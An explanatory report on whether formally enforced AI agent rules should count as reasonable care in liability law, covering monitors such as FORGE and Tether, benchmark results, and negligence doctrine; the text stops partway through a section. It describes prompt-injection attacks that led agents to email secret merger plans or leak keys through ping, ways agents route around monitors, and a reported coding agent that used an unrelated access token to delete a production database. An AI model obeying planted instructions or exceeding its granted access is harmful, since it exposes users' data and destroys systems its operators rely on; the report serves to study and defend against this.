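# Whether formal enforcement of AI agent policies should count as reasonable care in liability law

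## What are formal enforcement and reasonable care?

Formal enforcement is a way of controlling an AI agent, which is an AI system that can act through tools as well as produce text. Such an agent might issue refunds, send email or change records. The company using the agent writes some of its rules in a language with exact meaning. Software then checks each action the agent proposes against those rules and blocks any that they forbid. Reasonable care is a legal standard that requires the precautions a sensible person or firm would take in the circumstances, given the risk and the burden of reducing it. Courts apply it in negligence, the most general ground of liability for harm caused by carelessness.

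Formal enforcement becomes relevant to reasonable care when a company's agent harms someone even though the company installed such a checker and can prove that it applies its rules correctly. The company will ask the court to count the checker in its favour. But the proof covers only the checker's rules, and the harm may have come from something outside them.

### One refund rule, applied by a prompt, a judge and a checker

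Suppose an airline's website has an agent that answers passengers' questions and can issue refunds by sending a request to the booking system. The airline's agent policy, the set of rules for what the agent may do, includes "no refund after travel is completed". A passenger who flew home on Monday writes on Thursday to ask for her fare back.

The airline can put the rule in the prompt, the instructions that the AI model receives before the conversation starts. The model will probably turn the passenger down. But if her story is sad enough, or the model loses track of the dates, it may send the refund request anyway, and the booking system will pay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls such instructions a best-effort heuristic, with no formal guarantee that the agent will comply.

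A second AI model can judge whether an agent's action follows the rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a design in which this model reads the whole conversation before any action that would change a record, compares the action with a checklist and the written rules, and allows or blocks it. The judge can handle loosely worded rules, such as one that depends on whether a passenger who missed her return flight has "completed" her travel. But its answer is one model's judgment of another model's work, and the same facts may get a different answer next time.

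A formal checker pays no attention to the story. A component outside the model, called a reference monitor, intercepts the refund request, looks up the booking, finds that the passenger has flown the last leg, and blocks the payment. In Datalog, the rule language that Palumbo and colleagues use, the airline's rule could read:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, b), TravelCompleted(b).
```

In words, the rule blocks action *a* if *a* is a refund on booking *b* and travel on *b* is complete. Somebody has to decide in advance whether "TravelCompleted" is true for a passenger who missed her return flight, and the checker will then apply that decision every time.

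A formal checker can prevent many rule violations that a prompt alone does not. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, including some for an airline, to test an agent running on a fairly small open model. With the rules only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's record-changing actions broke at least one rule (36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about getting the customer's confirmation). With a formal checker, the figure was 2.6%, or 3 of 116 actions. The researchers scored the agent against a reference version of the rules rather than the version the checker enforced, which would explain the remaining violations.

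Stronger models seem to gain less from a checker. Palumbo and colleagues ran three leading models on the same benchmark, and their checker raised the share of airline tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%, but the share of retail tasks only from 86.3% to 87.4%. These figures measure task success rather than rule-breaking, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a checker's value as a precaution depends on how badly the agent behaves without one.

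AI judges have a different weakness in that they can raise many false alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents for rule-breaking, an AI judge flagged 159 of 207 cases (77%) as violations, while human reviewers found violations in 20%. The judge missed 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms. An airline that let this judge decide refunds would refuse many that it owed. However, the judge was scoring transcripts rather than live requests, and a better-calibrated one might do well on rules too vague to formalise.

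The formal checker has two limits that matter more for liability than its error rate. First, it checks what the agent does, not what it says. If the agent tells a passenger before she flies that she can claim a refund afterwards, it sends no refund request, so the checker has nothing to block. Yu and colleagues put rules about what an agent may say outside the scope of their system. Second, a checker is only as good as its specification, the formal version of the agent policy that it enforces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, concedes that enforcing a set of rules does not establish that the rules capture what people intended. The specification gap is the difference between the formal rules and what the airline, the passenger or the law requires of them.

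### What a passenger must prove in negligence

The agent wrongly told the passenger that she could claim the refund after her trip. Relying on this, she bought a full-fare ticket, and the airline then refused the refund under its rule. If she sues in negligence, she has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, sets out these elements, and the Supreme Court of Canada used the same ones in *Mustapha v. Culligan*, according to the UBC Wiki.

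A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. A company owes a general duty to take care not to injure the people it foreseeably puts at risk, or damage their property. The passenger's loss is what lawyers call a pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. US courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses, according to the Congressional Research Service. Her claim may therefore fail before a court considers what precautions the airline took. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that courts should widen the duty to cover economic injury when an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A mistaken answer about fares would hardly qualify, but an agent that stole from a customer's account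 might.

A checker matters most at the breach stage, where the passenger has to show that the airline fell short of reasonable care. The airline will reply by describing how it tested the agent, who monitored it, and which actions the checker could stop.

The passenger must also show that the breach caused her loss. The loss must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the two must be connected closely enough for the law to hold the airline responsible, which usually means that the airline could have foreseen that sort of loss. Suppose she argues that the airline was careless because it had no checker. That argument would fail on causation, because a checker enforcing the refund rule would not have stopped the agent from giving her a wrong answer.

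Damage, the remaining element, is simple here: she is out of pocket by the refund she expected.

### Liability that does not turn on carelessness

Under strict liability the defendant pays whether or not it was careful. The usual example is product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product liable for the injuries the defect causes. How far product liability applies to AI agents is uncertain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US courts have most often declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, and that product liability in many states mixes strict tests with tests much like negligence. It also describes a separate form of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and says that courts hesitate to extend it to new activities.

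Whether AI agents should fall under strict liability is still disputed. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that US courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the better main rule, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to others. By contrast, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties.

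Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. If an airline's driver carelessly hits a pedestrian while on company business, the airline pays, however well it trained the driver. If this rule applied to AI agents, the airline's use of a checker would have little effect on whether it was liable. English law probably does not apply the rule to AI agents. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements of the law, concluded in 2026 that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else is vicariously liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of that statement, adds two qualifications. First, an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's negligent use of AI. Second, a party that owes a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's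 duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable for harm an AI causes in breach of that duty, even if the decision to use AI was not negligent.

Although AI agents lack legal personality, Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that the law should treat them as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. On that view, the airline is liable for what its agent does, however careful its precautions were.

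### Five legal effects of a precaution

Where care does matter, the law can give a precaution more or less weight. The table lists the possibilities for the airline and its checker.

| Legal effect | What happens when a passenger sues |
|---|---|
| None | The court disregards the checker. |
| Evidence of care | The court weighs the checker along with everything else the airline did or failed to do. |
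| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court must conclude that the airline took care unless the passenger proves otherwise. |
| Safe harbour | A legal rule protects the airline from some or all liability because it met stated conditions. |
| Absence as evidence of carelessness | An airline that had no checker has to explain why not. |

Courts already treat precautions as evidence of care, so a checker can count as such evidence without any new law. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a developer that takes substantial precautions lowers the risk that a court will find it careless. They also note that, unless a legislature has provided otherwise, courts typically regard compliance with regulatory requirements as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. It would be odd if a company's own rules, however well enforced, counted for more than regulatory requirements do.

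The passenger already has to prove carelessness, but a rebuttable presumption of care would make this harder when the accident itself suggests fault. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault from the event without access to the car's data. Ramakrishnan would similarly let claimants reach a jury when a model plainly defies legitimate expectations of safe performance. Under a presumption of care, the passenger could no longer rely on the agent having done something absurd, and would need evidence about the rules, the checker or the way the airline connected it to its systems. The airline and its suppliers hold most of that evidence.

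A safe harbour goes further and normally takes legislation. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes the idea as a "carrot" that offers immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as third-party audits and public disclosures. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the conditions. Merely having a checker would be a very easy condition to meet, because a checker with one trivial rule would be enough.

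The last row of the table works against companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, another law firm's account of the UK statement, says that as AI tools spread, failing to use available technology may itself become a breach of duty. That remark is about professionals who decline to use AI, but the same reasoning applies to tools that control it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes verifying constraints and keeping logs fit for an investigation. The argument that a company was negligent because it didn't use a checker is weak in most industries for now, because norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, as Axios reports. It will get stronger if checkers become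 common and cheap, and it could succeed even if courts never accept a checker as proof of care.

### Which harms, and whose care

The whole question is which of these effects formal enforcement deserves, for which harms and for whom.

The refund rule shows why the type of harm matters, because the rule protects the airline. A mistaken refund costs the airline money but injures no passenger, so no passenger sues over it. Passengers will sue because the agent misinformed them or because the airline refused to pay money it owed them. A checker that enforces only the refund rule does almost nothing for these passengers, and may make things worse for those who are owed money by refusing them without exception. The airline could add rules that protect passengers, such as a block on changing a booking without the passenger's confirmation, and would then have a better claim to credit in cases about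 that kind of harm.

At least three companies may want the checker to count as reasonable care on their part. The developer builds the AI model or system, the deployer (here the airline) uses the agent in its own business, and a supplier may sell the checker. If the supplier translates "travel is completed" as "the departure date has passed", the checker will block refunds for passengers whose flights never left. The airline can say that it bought a respectable product and tested it, which may or may not be enough. The supplier can prove that the checker enforced its rule perfectly, but the rule itself was wrong. The developer played no part in the checker, though it might argue that it sold the model on the understanding that deployers would install one.

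If each company is excused because it took safeguards, the passenger could be left to bear the loss. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has published an account of discussions in which participants raised this problem. They said it was unclear who should bear the loss when all the parties had taken relevant safeguards but the agent still caused harm in an unexpected way.

No court appears to have considered the question yet. Searches of the web and the news on 6 December 2026 found no reported decision on formally enforced agent rules. Litigation over AI harms of any kind is new. In July 2026 the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court said few cases had reached the courts. The first major batch of US tort suits over general-purpose AI models is also recent. The 2024 Air Canada decision, the closest well-known ruling on an airline's AI, concerned what a chatbot told a passenger about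 a fare, not an action that a checker could have blocked.

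## How does formal enforcement work, and what does it guarantee?

A company that wants legal credit for its checker will have to explain what the checker does with each action and what it guarantees about the result. FORGE, a checker built by Palumbo and colleagues, is a good example to examine in detail because they describe each step, state the guarantee and its conditions, and tested the system on tasks that include airline customer service.

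### From a proposed refund to a verdict

FORGE treats everything that happens around an agent as a series of events. A passenger's message, the agent's request to look up a booking, and the booking system's answer are all events. Some events are also actions, meaning they change something outside the agent or are sensitive for security. When the agent tries to issue a refund, FORGE holds the request as a "candidate action" until it has a verdict. The check works the same way whatever the reason for the request, whether the model is confused or is following instructions that an attacker planted.

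FORGE records the events in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced, so a rule can take account of history. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data, then opens a confidential file and tries to email an outside address. The email request may look like any other, but in the graph arrows lead to it from both the document and the file. A rule can forbid outside emails with that combination behind them. Because FORGE draws an arrow wherever influence was possible, it will sometimes block an email that contains nothing secret.

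Before each verdict, FORGE turns the relevant part of this record into facts, which are short statements in a fixed format. Some describe the action and the events behind it. Others come from login credentials or from the company's own systems. The rules then derive further facts from these. The airline's refund rule, for example, could define completed travel in one line and forbid the refund in the next:

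```
TravelCompleted(b) :- LastFlight(b, f), Boarded(b, f).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a, b), TravelCompleted(b).
```

Travel on booking *b* is complete if *f* is the last flight on the booking and the passenger boarded it. The passenger who missed her return flight therefore has not completed travel, so the rule will not stop her refund.

For the passenger who flew home on Monday, FORGE would have these facts on Thursday:

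```
Refund(a1, b1).
LastFlight(b1, f1).
Boarded(b1, f1).
```

From the second and third facts, the first rule derives that travel on booking *b1* is complete. The second rule then derives a denial, and FORGE blocks the refund. For another passenger, whose return flight leaves next week, the facts would be:

```
Refund(a2, b2).
LastFlight(b2, f2).
```

Datalog treats any statement it cannot derive as false. No record shows that this passenger boarded her last flight, so Datalog treats her as not having boarded, and the rules do not produce a denial.

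The rules can derive both permissions and denials, and a denial overrides any permission. If they derive neither for a refund, FORGE applies the default the airline has chosen. The second passenger will get a refund if the default is to allow, but if it is to block, the airline needs another rule specifying which refunds are allowed.

The choice of default matters most when data are missing, because it then decides whether the airline or its passengers bear the loss. Suppose the boarding records fail to arrive on Thursday. The first passenger's data now look the same as the second's, and an airline that allows refunds by default will pay one that its rule forbids. If the airline instead blocks refunds by default and requires proof that the passenger has not flown, it will delay refunds that it owes.

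Once the rules have produced a verdict, FORGE either releases the refund request to the booking system or blocks it. If it blocks the request, it sends the agent an explanation so the agent can look for a permitted action.

### The guarantee and its two conditions

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a candidate action never executes if the rules derive a denial for it. The guarantee holds under complete mediation and faithful observation.

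Complete mediation means that every action the rules cover passes through the monitor before it takes effect. FORGE intercepts actions at the points where several common agent frameworks call their tools, and in two software libraries that programs use to make web requests. An agent whose code opens a raw network connection bypasses both, so the guarantee does not cover what it does over that connection. An airline could leave a simpler gap if its agent can also email the accounts department and staff there pay refunds on request. A check on the booking system's refund tool would not stop those refunds.

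Faithful observation means that the facts given to the monitor are true and complete for the rules it checks. The missing boarding records break this condition. It can also fail when part of the agent's software starts several tasks at once, because FORGE may then evaluate an action before recording everything that led to that action.

Both conditions concern how the airline installed the checker and connected it to its systems. A proof about Datalog cannot establish either, and neither can a supplier who has never seen the airline's booking system. Someone has to list the ways a refund can be paid and find out how reliable the boarding records are.

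A fact can also be accurate and still mean less than it seems to. FORGE's airline rules require the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. However, any confirmation earlier in the conversation counts, even one about a different booking. If a passenger agreed to change one booking, the agent could change another without breaking the rule, even with the monitor working perfectly.

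FORGE lets a rule take some of its facts from an AI model. Palumbo and colleagues used this feature in a personal assistant that answers questions about its owner's availability. One rule blocks any reply to the owner's manager that gives reasons for an absence, such as a medical appointment, and a model decides whether a reply does so. The researchers acknowledge that such a rule is "inherently probabilistic". FORGE will always act on the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. A company that describes its checker as formal should therefore be able to say which rules depend only on records and which depend on a model's judgment.

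The guarantee also covers only denials, so FORGE may still allow a wrong action, and the agent may not finish its task. It applies to the rules FORGE is given, which may be a bad translation of the written agent policy.

Within those limits the guarantee is strong, because it does not depend on how the agent behaves. If the airline changes models, a prompt that worked with the old model may fail with the new one, but the same guarantee holds as long as the new model's actions go through the same monitor.

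### Three meanings of "verified"

A supplier might call its checker "verified" on any of three grounds, and they support different claims in court.

| Claim | What it would mean for the airline | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor enforces the rules | No refund goes through if the rules derive a denial | The rules may forbid the wrong things |
| The rule set has a proved property | No sequence of allowed actions can, for example, refund the same booking twice | The monitor may misidentify an action, or the property may not be the one that matters |
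| The monitor's own code is correct | The program that applies the rules has no errors | The airline may feed it false facts or leave a route around it |

FORGE's guarantee is of the first kind. The argument for it is based on the design, which places the monitor between the agent and the tool so that a denied action cannot get through. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the monitor works, as does the code that intercepts actions and records events.

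Proofs about a rule set are useful because rules interact. A sequence of actions can do damage even when each step is harmless on its own, and a person reading a few dozen rules one at a time could easily miss that they allow such a sequence. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) describe a checker for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For the 24 rules used in their tests, they proved seven properties that hold however many actions the agent takes. One is that an agent that starts without secret data can never bring data labelled secret into its working memory. They also proved facts about the rule language itself, such as that adding a more permissive rule can never cancel an existing denial.

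These proofs are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", so Tether must identify which ones a real command performs. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any outgoing network traffic, and observes which operations the command requests from the operating system. If the rules allow all of those operations, Tether makes the changes permanent. If Tether misclassifies an upload, the data may leak even though the proofs remain valid.

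Sistla and colleagues tested this translation step rather than proving it correct. They generated many ways of moving data between files and compared Tether's result for each with the known answer. They also had an AI agent try to break through the defences. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. After the researchers fixed the gaps that the testing exposed, no attacks succeeded against the third version. This is good evidence that Tether improved, but it does not prove that no gaps remain.

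Proofs of the monitor's own code are harder to find. Tether has a partial one, because the Lean definition used in its proofs is also the program that applies the rules. The rest of the system, including the operating system, the network proxy and the translation of commands into abstract actions, has no such proof. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, has a formally verified procedure for evaluating those rules. Even with a perfect evaluator, the company that installs it would still have to ensure complete mediation and faithful observation.

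A lawyer who hears that a checker has been verified should ask what was proved and about which component. For example, a proof that no sequence of actions can leak a secret file is highly relevant to a data breach but not to a mistaken refund.

### Estimating how often an agent will fail

Probabilistic assurance estimates how likely an agent is to succeed or fail, rather than ruling out particular actions. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that monitors an agent and counts how often each action leads from one situation to another. From these counts it builds a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent chooses actions and each action has a set of possible outcomes with known probabilities. Software can then calculate, for example, the highest probability that the agent will finish its task, or the expected number of steps. AgentGuard updates the estimates as the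 agent runs, and can alert a person or trigger an automatic response if they cross a threshold.

AgentGuard's calculation is exact for its model, but the model is estimated from the agent's past behaviour. If the agent starts dealing with a new kind of customer, the old counts may no longer predict its behaviour. Developers also have to define by hand the situations that AgentGuard distinguishes. Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept, applied to an agent that repairs software, and gives no figures on how accurate its predictions are.

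A probabilistic system might estimate that two in a thousand of the airline's conversations will end with a forbidden refund. FORGE could prevent those refunds but would not measure how often the agent misinforms passengers. The probabilistic system could estimate that too, if someone could reliably recognise and record wrong answers. Such estimates may be more useful to a court weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk, but they give no assurance about any individual passenger.

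### What FORGE prevented in tests, and at what cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in several settings. The main results are as follows.

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to steal secret data by email | 5 of 5 succeeded | 0 of 5 succeeded |
| Unapproved queries to a drug database, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
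| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |

In the data-theft test, a user asked the agent to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained a fake compliance audit notice with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent's prompt prohibited this, but the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, no data leaked under any of three rule configurations, each tried five times, and the agent still completed a legitimate email task every time.

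Five trials of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are weak evidence of how often unprotected agents leak data. These limits matter less for the result with FORGE, because the block follows from the rules. The trials provide evidence that the interception worked in practice and that the rules still allowed ordinary work.

AgentDojo is a larger test. It hides hostile instructions in the information an agent receives during banking, travel and office tasks. The researchers ran 949 attacks and 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents in both columns of the table also had a simple prompt defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. With a stricter set of rules, the same monitor cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed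 only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The choice of rules therefore had a large effect on the agent's usefulness and a small effect on security.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts a harmful action, even if FORGE blocks it. After the researchers excluded these, 10 successes remained among 4,745 attacks. In all ten, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel, and the agent did so in its final reply. The monitor had no action to intercept, as with the airline agent's wrong answer about refunds.

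### Why task success is a poor measure of harm

The airline test used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that Yu and colleagues also used. FORGE raised task success on average. Success rose from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 82.5% to 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Such percentages are a poor measure of harm avoided, because the benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer certain required information. An agent can break a rule and still get full marks. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents broke the rules by looking up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those trials received full marks. An agent can also fail a task without harming anyone, for instance by refusing to make a change that the customer could easily make later.

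The record of blocked actions is more informative about harm than a success rate. FORGE blocked 93 actions in the airline tests. Of these, 42 were cancellations for which the customer was not eligible, where the rule mostly protects the airline's revenue. Another 22 involved bags the customer had not asked for, and 5 involved overcharging for baggage. A passenger could well have complained about these 27. An airline seeking credit for its checker would therefore do better to produce a breakdown like this, which would show whether the checker had prevented the sort of harm at issue.

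The airline tests also show that FORGE does not enforce a rule that nobody has formalised. The written agent policy told agents to make only one tool call at a time, but the researchers did not include this in the Datalog rules. Agents broke the instruction in 34.5% of tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it. Ignoring this instruction may be harmless, but FORGE would also fail to enforce a rule about telling passengers the price before charging them if the airline left it out.

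### Delay, expense and what agents do after a block

FORGE adds little delay of its own. In the airline tests, it typically reached a decision in under a thousandth of a second, and the average task took less than 7% longer and cost less than 4% more. Delays were longer when blocked agents had to try again. The data-theft scenarios took 7.6 to 11.1 seconds on average with FORGE, depending on the rules, against 5.3 seconds without it. In the drug-database test, the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. For most businesses these amounts would be trivial. They are likely to lose more from ordinary tasks that an agent no longer completes, and to spend more on writing the rules, which number several dozen in the airline set.

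What an agent does after a block also matters. In the airline tests, FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 of 600 trials, and in 52 of those the agent went on to complete the task. Other research is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that checking actions as an agent runs is the most mature way of enforcing rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one of those studies, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Many of the agents found another unsafe route.

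That finding comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest grade for certainty. The finding is still a reason to ask whether a company's rules cover the obvious alternatives to a forbidden action. If a rule forbids only ticket refunds, for example, an agent might issue a travel voucher for the same amount instead.

Tether's results appear stronger. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Auto Mode, an AI monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's rules in writing, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless runs than Tether did (3.5%) but caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

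The perfect score shows that formal rules can work very well on attacks they were designed for, but it should not be read as a prediction for attacks in general. The researchers left out runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether cannot yet follow in detail, and they refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks. They also found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other were beyond any formal monitor, because someone would have to read the content to see what was wrong, as with a malicious change to a program that the agent has permission to edit.

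### Why two studies of simpler checks disagree

FORGE and Tether are elaborate systems, and many companies will want something simpler. Two studies from 2026 used τ²-bench tasks to test "gates", small checks that run just before an agent changes a record. The study published in July found a clear benefit, but the one published in November found no significant effect.

In the July study, *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four short programs, or gates, that read the airline's database before a change goes through. One checks whether a booking can be cancelled by looking up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether any flight has left. With these gates, a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, completed 42.0% of airline tasks, up from 29.6%. The researchers repeated the experiment with three times as many trials and found almost the same gain. A stronger model, GPT-5.2,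 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test and the margin of error was wide.

Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 actions, all of them correctly according to the benchmark's model solutions. It was especially useful when a customer lied about the booking, because it checked the booking record rather than relying on the customer's account. The baggage gate was also deterministic, but only 2 of its 42 blocks were correct; a badly written deterministic check will repeat the same mistake every time.

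These gates also lack FORGE's guarantee. If one crashes, the action goes ahead, a choice Reddy and colleagues made to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate requests. A court may want to know about this setting, since a company could advertise a gate on every cancellation and still let some through unchecked. The gates also added nothing in the retail tasks, where the tools already block most forbidden changes. A company with well-built tools may therefore have already taken the precaution without buying a separate checker.

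The November study, reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), used a different kind of gate, in which an AI model read the agent policy and a shortened version of the conversation, then judged whether the proposed change was justified. Im tried three arrangements. In the first, the system recorded the model's objection and made the change anyway. In the second, the agent had up to two chances to revise its request, after which the change went ahead regardless. Only the third let a persistent objection block the change.

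Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Im found no significant reduction in either setting under the blocking arrangement. The retail rate was already so low that it could hardly fall. The airline results for the smaller of two agent models favoured blocking, but chance could easily explain the difference.

Im then traced two retail conversations in which the gate had interfered, and found that the judging model had not received the facts it needed. The system cut each message to its first 800 characters. In one conversation, the order's status came at character 950 and was cut off, so the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the status was unconfirmed. In the other, the shortened record left out the step where the customer proved her identity. Im did not measure how many of the other failures had the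 same cause.

The two studies therefore tested different kinds of gates. Reddy and colleagues' gates applied fixed rules to the database itself, while Im's relied on a model's reading of an incomplete summary, which is closer to the AI judge in *PolicyGuard* than to formal enforcement. The studies also used different agent models, and the main outcome was task success in July but forbidden changes in November. These differences make Im's result weak evidence against formal enforcement.

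It is better evidence of how much enforcement depends on giving the checker an accurate and complete record. A Datalog rule that required proof of the order's status would also have blocked the legitimate change if it had received the same shortened record. In a dispute over its checker, a company would need to show both the rules and the facts the checker had at the time.

The November study is also relevant to how a company could show that its checker works. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations. An AI judge that read the transcripts passed all 11 because the conversations had ended politely and seemed to have gone well. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether the log recorded one. An airline that relied on an AI judge to audit its agent could sincerely report no violations even though its own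 database recorded forbidden cancellations.

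## How can a partial guarantee give false assurance?

False assurance is the belief that a system is safe because someone has proved that part of it follows certain rules. An airline could correctly prove that its AI agent's checker blocks every refund the airline's rules forbid, and passengers could still lose money because the formal version of a rule misstates the written one, the written rule is unlawful, the agent acts through a route the checker does not cover, or the checker uses incorrect information.

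### When the formal rule misstates the written one

Formal enforcement requires someone to translate the written agent policy into formal rules. AI models can now do much of this work, which researchers call autoformalization. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes rules in the policy language Cedar and two critics review them. One is ordinary software that rejects syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. The other is an AI model that judges whether the rules match the original text. The paper calls the rules "formally verified", but the formal checks establish only that the rules are well formed, not that they mean the same as the written policy.

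Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, a set of simulated tasks for agents that use medical records. The benchmark has no safety rules, so they used 88 that Hong and colleagues had written for an earlier study, 23 of which Hong's team had coded by hand. Mondl's team replayed recordings of agents at work and counted how many their Cedar rules would have blocked. In 300 recordings of ordinary tasks, agents with Hong's protections broke none of the 23 hand-coded rules. The Cedar rules would still have blocked 167 of these recordings (55.7%), which Mondl's team takes as evidence that their rules cover more of the written policy.

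A high block rate is weak evidence of a good translation. The agents tried to change a medical record in 86 of those 300 recordings, and Cedar blocked 85 of those 86. The agents may have broken a rule nearly every time, or the rules may have been far too strict. The study does not show which, because it neither measured whether agents could still do useful work nor compared each block with a human's reading of the rules. One of the two rules that fired most often required confirmation before any change. If nobody in the recordings was available to confirm, that rule would block every change regardless of its merits. The figures also imply that Cedar blocked 82 recordings in which the agent never tried to change anything, although the paper treats such recordings as impossible to block.

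Mondl and colleagues do not say how many of the 88 rules their system covers. To make the comparison fairer, a separate AI model transcribed some of the Cedar rules from the code of Hong's tools rather than from the written policy. A hospital could not conclude from these results that its own rules would be translated accurately.

Older studies directly tested whether models' formal translations had the right meaning, and the results were poor. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of the output was syntactically valid, but GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model's 34.2%. Current models probably do much better. But a rule can still pass every automatic check and be wrong, so a company should also test its rules on cases that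 people have already decided, and count both the actions the rules wrongly allow and those they wrongly block.

Rules written by people have the same weakness. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used this exception. The attacker hid instructions in a code file that got the agent to read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. A monitor that perfectly enforced the same list of permitted commands would still have allowed the attack.

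### When the written rule is itself wrong

If the written rule is unlawful, a checker built from a faithful translation will still enforce it. For example, an airline's policy might say "no refund after travel is completed". Under EU law, a passenger whom the airline seats in a lower class than she paid for can claim back part of her fare. She will usually do so after the flight, when the checker would block the refund.

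None of the three meanings of "verified" described earlier covers this fault, because each takes the rules as given, as do most tests. Hong and colleagues had an AI model draft medical rules for their research, then expanded them through a hazard analysis. Even a perfect translation of those rules would not have shown that an agent following them gives patients proper care.

Formal enforcement makes an unlawful rule easier to correct once somebody notices it. The airline can change one line and use its log of blocked refunds to identify the passengers it needs to repay. But a lawyer has to read the rules first, and a proof that the checker enforces them gives nobody a reason to ask for that review.

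### The PocketOS deletion and routes around a monitor

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), PocketOS's founder describes how an agent working on a routine task in a test environment ran into a problem with login credentials. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave access to everything else in the account, including the live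 data. One web request deleted the database and the backups PocketOS relied on.

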